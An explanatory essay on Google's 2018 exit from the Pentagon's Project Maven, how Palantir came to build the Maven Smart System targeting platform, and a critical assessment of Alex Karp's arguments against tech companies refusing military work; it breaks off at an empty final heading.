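# Alex Karp, Palantir and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

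## What Google withdrew from in 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017. It first applied artificial intelligence to drone video, and later to many other kinds of military intelligence. Google joined in September 2017. When this became public in March 2018, thousands of Google employees protested, and in June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, the software company that became Maven's best-known supplier. He has made Google's decision his main example of Silicon Valley failing the US military.

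Karp, who holds a doctorate in social theory from Frankfurt, founded Palantir in 2003 with the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and three others. Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered records so that its staff can search and compare them, and soldiers and spies were among the first to use it. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine officer who would later run Maven, helped bring the software to US forces in Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Governments supplied more than half of Palantir's revenue in 2024, so Karp has a commercial stake in the question of which technology companies the Pentagon can rely on. One member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life" after the company's Pentagon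 business had seemed to be winding down.

### Why the Pentagon started Maven, and how it first worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the programme in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work thought the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to move much faster. The new team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

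The Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI, described teams working around the clock to get through a fraction of what one drone recorded. They counted cars and people by eye and typed the totals into spreadsheets or slides, and nobody looked at most of the footage. Outside experts had advised the department to begin using AI on a data-rich problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little damage. Counting cars seemed to qualify, but Allen noted that the same footage can also help a commander decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target.

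Maven's software used deep learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. To supply the examples, military analysts and a commercial labelling company marked what each image contained, concentrating on 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against ISIS, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. By December 2017 they had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. The software needed that many because it had to cope with different altitudes, camera angles and resolutions.

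Maven then used the labelled images to train a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts until its answers match the labels. Training took so much computation that Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors. The trained model marked the people, vehicles and other objects it detected in new footage, usually inside the program analysts already used to watch drone video. An analyst looked at the marks and decided what to do about them. Developers revised the models in response to users' complaints. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He told a technology conference in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

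Accounts of how well this worked differ sharply. Allen, writing within weeks of the first deployment, called it an "incredible success" and reported strong praise from users. According to Manson's later account, as Kraus relates it, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. More than half of its detections were wrong in that early period. It improved, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Manson interviewed hundreds of people and had years of hindsight, so her account is probably more reliable. On that evidence, Google was working on an early and unreliable aid to video analysts, not yet the targeting platform that Maven later became.

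### Google's contract

Google won its share of the work after what Aileen Black, one of its sales staff, called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" in an internal email. In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes both emails. Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under terms that allowed press releases only if both sides agreed.

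After the story broke, Google described its role as modest. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free and open-source machine-learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This account was incomplete at best. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use its technology, and Google engineers worked continually with the military on improvements, including to the user interface. About 50 people on the project met Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, in October 2017.

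Accounts of the contract's value also differ. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that it was "only" for $9 million. Black had written in September 2017 that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She added that, as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue. Black's wording fits the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven's suppliers at least as well, and Maven's entire budget in fiscal 2020 was $221 million, so $250 million a year is a doubtful measure of what Google gave up.

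The sales team had another reason to want the contract. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to commercial cloud services. The Pentagon would soon seek a supplier for those services, at $10 billion over ten years. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she thought "priceless".

### The protest and the decision

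Word of the project spread inside Google in late February 2018. Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018) that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full, opened with the statement that "Google should not be in the business of war". The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven at once, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

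Greene had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those purposes. They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit, and would place it among "companies like Palantir, Raytheon, and General Dynamics". They said Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make the work any safer for Google, because Google reaches into the lives of billions of users.

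In May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning and that nearly 4,000 had now signed the petition against Maven. Some of those leaving thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in someone's death. Others were at least as angry that executives had, in their view, stopped listening. Gizmodo also saw a difficulty in the protesters' position, because if Google was supplying only open-source software, as it claimed, the Pentagon could keep using it without Google.

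Greene told her staff on Friday 1 June 2018 that Google would work on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019 and would not seek another. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts, and that more than 700 academics had signed their own letter against the project. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) excerpts a Gizmodo account in which Greene explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Greene does not call the work wrong in either account.

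Google's exit was also incomplete. Early in 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. According to The Intercept, which obtained the email, this company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, a "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI", and Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team kept using them afterwards while another company maintained them. The Pentagon did lose Google's engineers and whatever they would have built next.

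### The AI Principles

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported them in the context of the pressure over Maven, though the principles do not mention the programme. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise not to use AI for weapons.

Alongside seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy. One was technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Another was weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The other two were "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

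Directly below that list, Google said it would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". It named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to actively look for more such work. The employees had asked for a stricter policy banning all "warfare technology".

Maven itself might have passed the test. The principal purpose of a program that counts vehicles for an analyst is analysis. If the analyst's report leads to an air strike, the program arguably facilitated injury, but whether it did so *directly* is a matter of judgement. Google had left itself room for such judgements. It said it would consider, among other factors, whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building custom ones, which helps explain how its reviewers could approve basic computing for Maven's next contractor.

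### The JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was a larger commercial test of the principles that autumn. Google's sales team had already had the $10 billion cloud contract in mind a year earlier. The winner would hold classified military data and provide computing for weapons systems that the Pentagon had not yet developed. Google dropped out in October 2018, four days before bids were due.

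In a statement that appears in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said it was not bidding because it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI Principles and because parts of the work lay outside its current government certifications. It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the contract if several companies could have shared it. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found the late timing hard to explain. She also noted the complaint, useful to Karp's side of the argument, that Google was declining Pentagon work on principle while developing Dragonfly, a search engine censored to suit the Chinese Communist Party.

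Google's withdrawal from the JEDI bidding is therefore weak evidence that it refused on moral grounds. Google lacked the certifications to do the whole job, and Amazon was the favourite to win it. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and replaced it with a contract open to several suppliers. Google won a place on that contract in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, while its AI Principles were still in force.

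### Four kinds of refusal

People arguing about 2018 often confuse four things a company can do. The first is to decline to renew a contract, which ends one job but doesn't commit the company to anything afterwards. This is all Greene announced on 1 June.

A company can refuse weapons work, as Google did six days later. This kind of refusal is a military AI pledge, a company's public promise not to supply its AI for some or all military uses. The pledge binds the company on future contracts until the company withdraws it. Google's pledge covered only some military uses.

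A company can also refuse all military work. The Tech Workers Coalition, a tech industry labour group, called for this in April 2018, petitioning Google, IBM and Amazon to stop working with the Defense Department. Google never agreed to this, and said in its principles that it would still do some military work. It is therefore wrong to accuse the company of abandoning the military altogether.

Finally, a company can sell to the military with usage restrictions, which are contract or policy terms that bar particular uses of its AI. It remains a supplier, and the argument moves to what the customer may do with the product. Google's statement that its Maven work was for "non-offensive uses only" resembles such a restriction, but Greene conceded in 2018 that the company could not control every downstream use of its technology. The AI company Anthropic is a clearer case. *Employee revolt once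 forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms, which let the government use a company's AI for anything the law allows, and that the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

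## What Palantir took over, and what it did not

Many accounts of Project Maven say that Palantir "took over" from Google. This could mean that Palantir inherited Google's contract, maintained the algorithms Google had supplied, built the platform in which soldiers now see Maven's results, or just became the programme's leading supplier. One of these claims can be true without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different.

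### The Business Insider report

The claim spread in December 2019, when Becky Peterson of Business Insider reported that Palantir was working on Maven. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) quotes her central passage, in which one person familiar with the project said Palantir was working with the Defense Department on AI to analyse drone video. Palantir's staff, who kept clients' names quiet even inside the company, called the project "Tron", after the 1982 film.

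The passage relies on only one anonymous source, but later evidence confirms that Palantir was working on Maven. The passage doesn't cover how Palantir got the work, when the work began, or whether it was connected to Google's contract. Other outlets made that connection. The Next Web wrote that Palantir had stepped up "to fill the void", and AI News (2019) wrote that another company had "happily picked up" what Google abandoned. The Next Web also wrongly described Maven as a system for deploying and monitoring autonomous drones, so its account of the handover deserves little weight.

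CNBC asked Karp about the reports in January 2020. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies* (Feuer, 2020) quotes him as replying, "If this were true, I'd be very proud." He did not confirm that Palantir was on the project, and he asked whether soldiers would trust a software supplier that drops out when its work becomes controversial. He later spoke much more openly about Maven, boasting in December 2024 that it had "really changed the history of the world", as Kraus notes.

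### Google's contract and its algorithms

Palantir was working on Maven before Google left. Kraus, summarising Katrina Manson's 2026 book, writes that in 2018 Drew Cukor began working with a few organisations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, on a platform made specially for Maven. Google's work on object recognition continued until March 2019, so the two companies were probably doing different jobs on Maven for some months.

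The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a slightly different order of events in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It writes that Palantir "stepped in shortly after" Google withdrew in 2018. The difference may only be over what counts as the withdrawal, since Google announced its decision nine months before it stopped work. Neither account describes the Pentagon transferring Google's contract to Palantir.

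After Google left, a company maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company, but it cannot have been Palantir, which Apple has never owned. The company was still maintaining the algorithms in December 2019, when The Next Web reported that Palantir had taken over.

It is unclear what happened to the algorithms after that. Peterson's source described Palantir as building AI to analyse drone video, so the company may have done some of the same kind of work as Google. Responsibility for that part of Maven later went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a government body that analyses satellite and aerial imagery. In Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program* (2022), the agency's departing head said it would gain control of Maven's imagery AI, including the labelled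 data and the algorithms. CSIS confirms that NGA then handled production of Maven's computer-vision models, the programs that find objects in images.

### The other suppliers

Journalists have named Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Palantir, as Google's successors, but Microsoft and Amazon were already involved in Maven before Google left. Microsoft was among the companies that Cukor recruited at the start, and the Google employees' protest letter of April 2018 named both companies as participants. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a group that studies government contracts, later found records of their Maven work, from which Carnevale's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* concluded that they "picked up the pieces". They may well have expanded their work when Google left.

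Poulson put the combined payments to Amazon and Microsoft at at least $50 million. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), he called it "questionable" to say that Palantir and the defence company Anduril had taken over from Google, because public records did not show what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing. He also mentioned Rebellion Defense, a Palantir competitor whose contribution to Maven had reportedly failed. Google had won a small contract to sell AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard, but Poulson could not establish what the contract meant for the battlefield.

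The programme had many suppliers by design. Cukor's team hired start-ups as well as large companies, and Palantir's platform displays detections made by other suppliers' software. When Palantir won its largest Maven contract in 2024, its head of defence growth, Shannon Clark, told reporters that the company would build other firms' AI into the system, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024).

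### How Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System

Cukor wanted a single platform that would show Maven's data, video and detections together. Palantir's prototype "largely won out" over the alternatives, in Kraus's words, and eventually became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the system could help directly with targeting.

In May 2023, the Pentagon published a notice justifying its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir without competition, for $13 million. It argued that rival systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations" to meet its requirements. Palantir's existing integrations had therefore become a large part of its advantage. According to Poulson, Palantir had previously held a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022. That contract began eighteen months after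 Google's ended, which is another reason to doubt that it replaced Google's.

These connections matter because the platform mainly brings scattered information together. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Computer-vision models label possible targets in drone or satellite imagery, and the platform draws a yellow box around each one. A user selects a detection and turns it into a target. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and the time each would need. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Later versions added a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, so that users could ask questions about the data in ordinary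 language.

Google had described its own Maven work as non-offensive, a description that would be hard to apply to the Maven Smart System. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps early in the Ukraine war, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. A human still approves each target, but one officer described to Manson how quickly a user can agree to the algorithm's conclusions, one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

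Official descriptions of who owns the platform seem to conflict. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a public demonstration. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) cites an October 2026 Marine Corps message that described it as "government-owned, contractor-operated" and also as commercial software containing the department's own data and interfaces. Most likely, Palantir owns the underlying product and the government owns the data and much of what has been built around the product. If so, the government could keep its data but would still struggle to replace Palantir.

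### Contracts and users

The Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. It was meant to expand the platform from a prototype used by a limited number of operators to a system for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A further five-year contract, worth up to $99.8 million, made access easier for the individual military services, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*.

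In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the $480 million contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion, citing growing demand from the commands. The ceiling is only the most the government may spend. *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (DefenseScoop, 2025) quotes an Army official as saying that "no acquisition decisions have been made". By mid-2026 the government had committed about $329 million under the contract, roughly a quarter of the maximum, according to the contracts database HigherGov. It also records that the Army asked for one bid in 2024 and received one.

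The number of users has grown quickly too, though the early figures are not quite comparable with the later ones. In May 2025 NGA's director counted more than 20,000 active Maven users across more than 35 military software tools, but some of those users may not have used Palantir's platform. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands on 1 October. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

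The platform is also spreading beyond targeting and beyond the United States. By September 2026 the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). NATO bought its own version in spring 2025 for the command that runs its operations. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

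### Use in Ukraine and Iran

Kraus judges that Maven's breakthrough came in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. The corps called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. They often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise position. The corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest.

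The corps also measured the platform's performance in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting team of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the clearest public evidence that the platform saves labour, though an exercise is easier than a war against an enemy who hides and deceives.

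The United States used the platform on a much larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. According to CSIS, the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill cites the Pentagon's figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Stanley told a conference in September that the total had reached 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In testimony to Congress (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026), Stanley credited the platform and a related data system with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds".

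These figures show that the military relied heavily on Maven, but not how many targets the military would have struck with older methods, how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong, or how many civilians died. Stanley's office runs the platform, so he has reason to present it well. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although Stanley's demonstration had led people to conclude that it was.

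### The two "program of record" dates

A programme of record is one with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Some sources say Maven became one in 2023, and others say 2026. The official statements refer to different parts of Maven.

NGA announced on 2 November 2023 that it had "formally designated NGA Maven as a program of record", effective 7 November, according to Defense Daily. Maven's director, Rachel Martin, confirmed the date at an industry conference, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. NGA Maven was the agency's share of the programme, and its stated purpose was to develop AI for imagery and other geographical data. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had received other parts of Maven when the programme was split in 2022, paid for licences to the Maven Smart System.

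The later date comes from a memo of 9 March 2026, in which the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System itself a programme of record by the end of September. The change would give it "stable funding and resourcing", he wrote, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). It would also give Palantir's platform the status that NGA's part of Maven had received in 2023. Feinberg moved the platform's administration from NGA to CDAO, and its contracts to an existing Army agreement. A 2024 Palantir press release had not distinguished the platform from NGA's part, and described Project Maven as a whole as having become a programme of record at NGA.

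It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. Stanley's testimony in May described the transition as still under way, and Harper's report of 22 September mentioned only Feinberg's order. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November. The new status probably matters more to Palantir than the date, because it makes the platform harder to cancel. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop warned that making it the military's central command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

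### Which meaning holds up

There is strong evidence that Palantir built the platform Maven's users see. The evidence also supports calling Palantir the leading supplier, as CSIS does, although Maven's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot rank the companies by what they earned. There is no good evidence that Palantir inherited Google's contract, and Manson's account contradicts the idea that it took over Google's algorithms when Google left.

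Google's departure may still have helped Palantir. Google's engineers had worked on Maven's user interface as well as its object recognition, and a company of that size could have competed to build the platform if it had stayed. But Palantir won the platform work with a prototype it had begun while Google was still on the programme, and the targeting system it later built went far beyond the work Google had given up.

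## Karp's argument against refusing military work

Karp's case against Google depends on whether Google was wrong to leave Maven, not on whether Palantir inherited its contract. He was making a similar argument by January 2019, when he told CNBC at Davos that technology companies' resistance to defence contracts was "borderline craven" and a "loser position" that the average person could not understand. CNBC's *Palantir CEO rips his Silicon Valley peers* (2019) gave Google's exit from Maven as the example. That September, Karp named Google and Maven himself in an article for the Washington Post.

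He has made the argument in pieces over seven years. Put together, his statements contain four premises:

1. Elected officials and judges, not company executives, should decide contested questions of policy. Karp argued this in the Post in 2019, and again in a letter that Palantir included in its share-listing filing of August 2020.
2. A company that drops a defence contract under pressure from its staff takes such a decision itself. This also comes from the Post article.
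3. A company is inconsistent if it refuses the US military while taking other government contracts or selling to America's adversaries. Karp raised the point about adversaries on CNBC in January 2019 and the point about other contracts in the Post.
4. America's rivals will build AI weapons anyway, so refusal only weakens the West. Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an article for the New York Times, gave the fullest version, and he has repeated it since.

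Karp concludes that American technology companies should build what the armed forces ask for. *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of his 2025 book that Palantir posted on X in April 2026, states this most bluntly: when a Marine wants a better rifle or better software, "we should build it". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reported that the post drew 32 million views within days, and took its argument to be aimed at employee resistance like Google's.

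### Premise 1: officials should decide, not executives

When Karp wrote the Post article, small groups were rallying outside Palantir's office every week or so over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that deports people, so he was defending Palantir's contracts as well as attacking Google. He argued that immigration is a political problem, not a software one, and that neither executives "living in an elite bubble" nor he himself should settle it. In the 2020 letter, he granted that Silicon Valley's engineers are unusually good at making software but denied that they have any special knowledge of "how society should be organized or what justice requires", a line that Euromoney's *Corporate finance* quotes.

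Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, replied the same month. Karp had accepted one limit, that no company leader should knowingly let anyone use the company's products illegally. Posner (2019), in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*, called obeying the law "necessary but insufficient". He argued that companies choose whom they do business with and so must deal with the harm that results.

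The best reply is that citizens disagree about what counts as harm, so an executive who goes beyond the law to enforce his own view of drone warfare replaces a public judgement with a private one. This argument has some force where legislators have debated and settled a question, but much less where the law has not caught up with the technology. Karp wrote in the same article that society still had to work out how to manage AI and facial recognition. Until it does, someone inside the company has to make those decisions.

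Palantir makes such decisions too. In the 2020 letter Karp said the company had turned down opportunities to sell data, and wrote "We have chosen sides", as Tech Monitor reported. In 2023 he was proud that Palantir had never done business in Russia. In its human rights policy, Palantir promises to "proactively vet risk ahead of engagement", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025). The centre thought this contradicted a 2020 company blog post that made customers responsible for how the software is used.

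Karp can answer that turning away Russia does not frustrate any decision by an elected American government. This answer works, but it changes the principle to one that lets executives make moral choices about customers as long as they do not turn down their own government. That is a claim about loyalty, and the fact that nobody elected the executives does not establish it.

### Premise 2: dropping a contract means taking the decision

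Karp blamed the Google executives who gave way, not the workers who objected: "The U.S. Marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk." But a Marine swears an oath and enlists for a fixed term, and may leave when it ends. Google also completed its contract term before withdrawing from Maven.

Google also did not reverse the government's decision to use AI on drone video. A company that refuses to sell overrules the government only if nobody else can do the work, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers, some of which had worked on the project from the start.

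Karp's supporters could reply that refusal may spread, and that if every company with leading AI refused, their executives would together have decided military policy. This was a reasonable worry in 2018, when activists were petitioning several companies at once, but not every company refused. That October, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, and that Amazon would keep working with it.

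The worry is greatest when the government cannot easily replace a supplier. By 2023 the Pentagon was describing Palantir in similar terms to justify buying the Maven Smart System without competition. Karp's premise therefore fits today's Palantir better than it fits the Google of 2018. But the government has powers even over a supplier it cannot easily replace. Karp relied on those powers in March 2026 when he warned that companies which "screw the military" could bring on nationalisation, according to Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*.

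Fortune (2023) reported that in January 2023 Karp told people who object to military work "Don't work here", and suggested that companies like Palantir put off two-thirds of potential employees. If individual engineers may refuse military work, executives who depend on them have a staffing problem as well as a moral one. Karp could fairly answer that the Maven signatories were a minority at Google, and that Pichai could have moved them to other projects.

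### Premise 3: refusing only the military is inconsistent

In the Post, Karp criticised companies that take well-paid work from the police or the armed forces while "stiff-arming the government" over other jobs. He wrote that their moral stand is "tainted by self-interest". He had gone further on CNBC, saying that Silicon Valley tells Americans it will not support their defence and then sells its products to an adversary.

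Peter Thiel, Karp's co-founder, used the point about adversaries to accuse Google. At a conference in Washington in July 2019, he asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's AI work and whether its managers believed Chinese intelligence had infiltrated them. He then asked if that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. Gruber (2019), who published the wording, did not know whether the accusations had any merit. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's 'Seemingly Treasonous' Acts* reports that Thiel wanted the FBI and the CIA to put the questions to Google "in a not excessively gentle manner".

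Thiel's evidence, set out in the New York Times, was that Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing while leaving Maven. Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025), a sympathetic review of Karp's book, adds that China's policy of "civil-military fusion" obliges researchers there to share all their work with the army. This probably overstates the policy, which promotes such sharing but does not require every laboratory to share everything. Thiel identified a real risk that China's army would benefit from Google's research, but running a research laboratory is not the same as taking a military contract, and he did not show that Google chose to work for the army.

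Writing in the Post two months later, Karp called Google's exit "wrong" but did not take up the charge of treason or mention China. He said only that executives weigh their beliefs alongside business interests at home and abroad. *The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book Karp wrote with Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, mostly accuses engineers of indifference to their country.

The charge of inconsistency has force against Google, which was also developing a censored search engine for China in 2018. But showing that two choices conflict does not show which one is wrong. Google could have removed the conflict by dropping the search engine and still stayed out of Maven. A company can also consistently take some government work and refuse the rest if it has a principled line between them. Google's AI Principles drew such a line, though it was vague.

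Karp's remark about self-interest also applies to him. *Palantir’s Manifesto Promises a Dystopian Future* (Spiers, 2026) calls his philosophy convenient for a billionaire who runs a defence contractor, and puts his 2024 compensation at $6.8 billion. Karp admitted in 2023 that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", and said that its interests and the country's were aligned. An argument may be sound even if the person making it profits from it, but by the same reasoning Google's refusal may also have been right even though its executives were protecting the brand. Karp's self-interest matters most where readers have to take his word, such as on how much Palantir's software helps soldiers.

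### Premise 4: rivals will build AI weapons anyway

In the 2023 article Karp compared AI with the atomic bomb. He granted that fears about advanced AI were "not unjustified", and he wanted guardrails on its ability to connect itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he wrote that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and argued that a country that hesitates to build AI weapons will negotiate from weakness. By 2025 he had shortened this to "either we win or China will win" in a remark to CNBC, quoted in OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*.

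The article also gives a misleading account of Maven. Google had worked on object recognition, but Karp described the project it left as "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations", a description that fits the platform Palantir built later.

Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, rejects the goal itself and wants the country to unite around something other than more efficient killing machines. Spiers disputes the claim about rivals, denying that adversaries build first and ask questions later, and argues that an unrestrained arms race can undermine deterrence. Her criticism is partly mistaken, because she takes Karp to mean that adversaries will use any devastating weapon they have, when he claims only that they will develop such weapons. His claim is plausible, though outsiders know little about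 how fast adversaries are developing them. Kraus reports that when Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, he told her it was very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind.

Karp's conclusion that American companies should not refuse military work is weaker than his premise that China will build AI weapons regardless. One company's refusal weakens the United States only to the extent that other suppliers cannot fill the gap. After Google left, the Pentagon still got a targeting system, which it used on thousands of targets in Iran. Google's engineers might have helped it get a better one sooner, but nobody has shown this. Even a country that needs AI weapons may also be better off without a particular one that is unreliable.

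Much of the dispute over premise 2 also depends on whether other suppliers could replace Google. If they could not, Karp is right that Google's exit overruled the government and weakened the West. But what happened to Maven after 2019 suggests that they could, and so that the exit did not overrule the government or do much to weaken the West.

### "No company should have to work for the government"

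This sentence from the Post article is Karp's largest concession. He then said that the trouble starts when companies want some government contracts and refuse others, which suggests that a company that takes no government work does nothing wrong. That narrows his conclusion from "do not refuse the military" to "do not refuse the military while accepting other government contracts". One could read the sentence more narrowly, as ruling out legal compulsion but leaving a moral duty in place. But Karp would then have had to say where the duty comes from, and in 2019 he did not.

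Karp has since argued that technology companies are in debt to the state. In 2020 he wrote that the corporate form is "a product of the state". In 2023 he said that Silicon Valley's debt to the country remained unpaid, and by 2025 he and Zamiska were writing of an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. They point out that Fairchild, a pioneer of the semiconductor industry, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites, and that for a time after the Second World War all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. They complain that today's engineers live under American military protection while sharing none of the burden.

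On this view, even a company that has never sold to the government owes it something, so the 2019 concession holds only as a point about legal compulsion. In its 2026 summary, Palantir goes further and proposes that the country consider moving away from an all-volunteer army.

The history is accurate, but it is not enough to establish Karp's conclusion. The government received the satellites and missiles it paid for, and technology companies and their staff pay taxes, which are the ordinary way of sharing the cost of defence. A company could also meet a debt to the country through work in medicine or education, which Karp and Zamiska themselves regret that the industry neglected along with military technology. The 2019 argument is narrower and better supported than the later one.

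### Did refusal cost civilian lives?

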